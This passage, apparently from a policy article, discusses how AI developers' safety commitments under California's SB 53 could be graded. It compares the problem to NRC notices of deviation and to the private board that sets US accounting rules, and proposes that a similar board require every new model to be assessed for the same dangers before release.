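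Graders could limit the problem by reading unclear promises as a reasonable reader would, and by ignoring labels such as "aspirational" if the rest of the document presents a commitment as firm. They could also treat trivial lapses lightly when a developer discloses them, which would make precise promises less risky. Anthropic might have had more reason to keep quiet about its three-day delay in 2024 if admitting it could have cost the company $1 million.

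These measures would help with unclear promises but not with clear, weak ones, because a developer that promises very little will rarely commit a violation that can be graded. The NRC's notice of deviation has the same limit, since the agency can send one only when a company has made a voluntary commitment and broken it.

The remaining solution is for someone other than the companies to set minimum requirements. Dean Ball, a policy analyst now at OpenAI, has argued that SB 53's lack of prescriptive rules may be a strength, because policymakers can't define the best standards while the technology is changing so fast. Gallagher accepts that policymakers should not write the technical standards but objects to leaving them to the companies. She points to US accounting, where a private board of experts writes the rules and a federal regulator oversees the board.

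For grading, a similar board for AI would only need to require each developer to assess every new model for the same few dangers, finish the assessment before release and publish the results. Developers could still choose their own methods, but a company that skipped the assessment could be graded even if it had never promised to do one.
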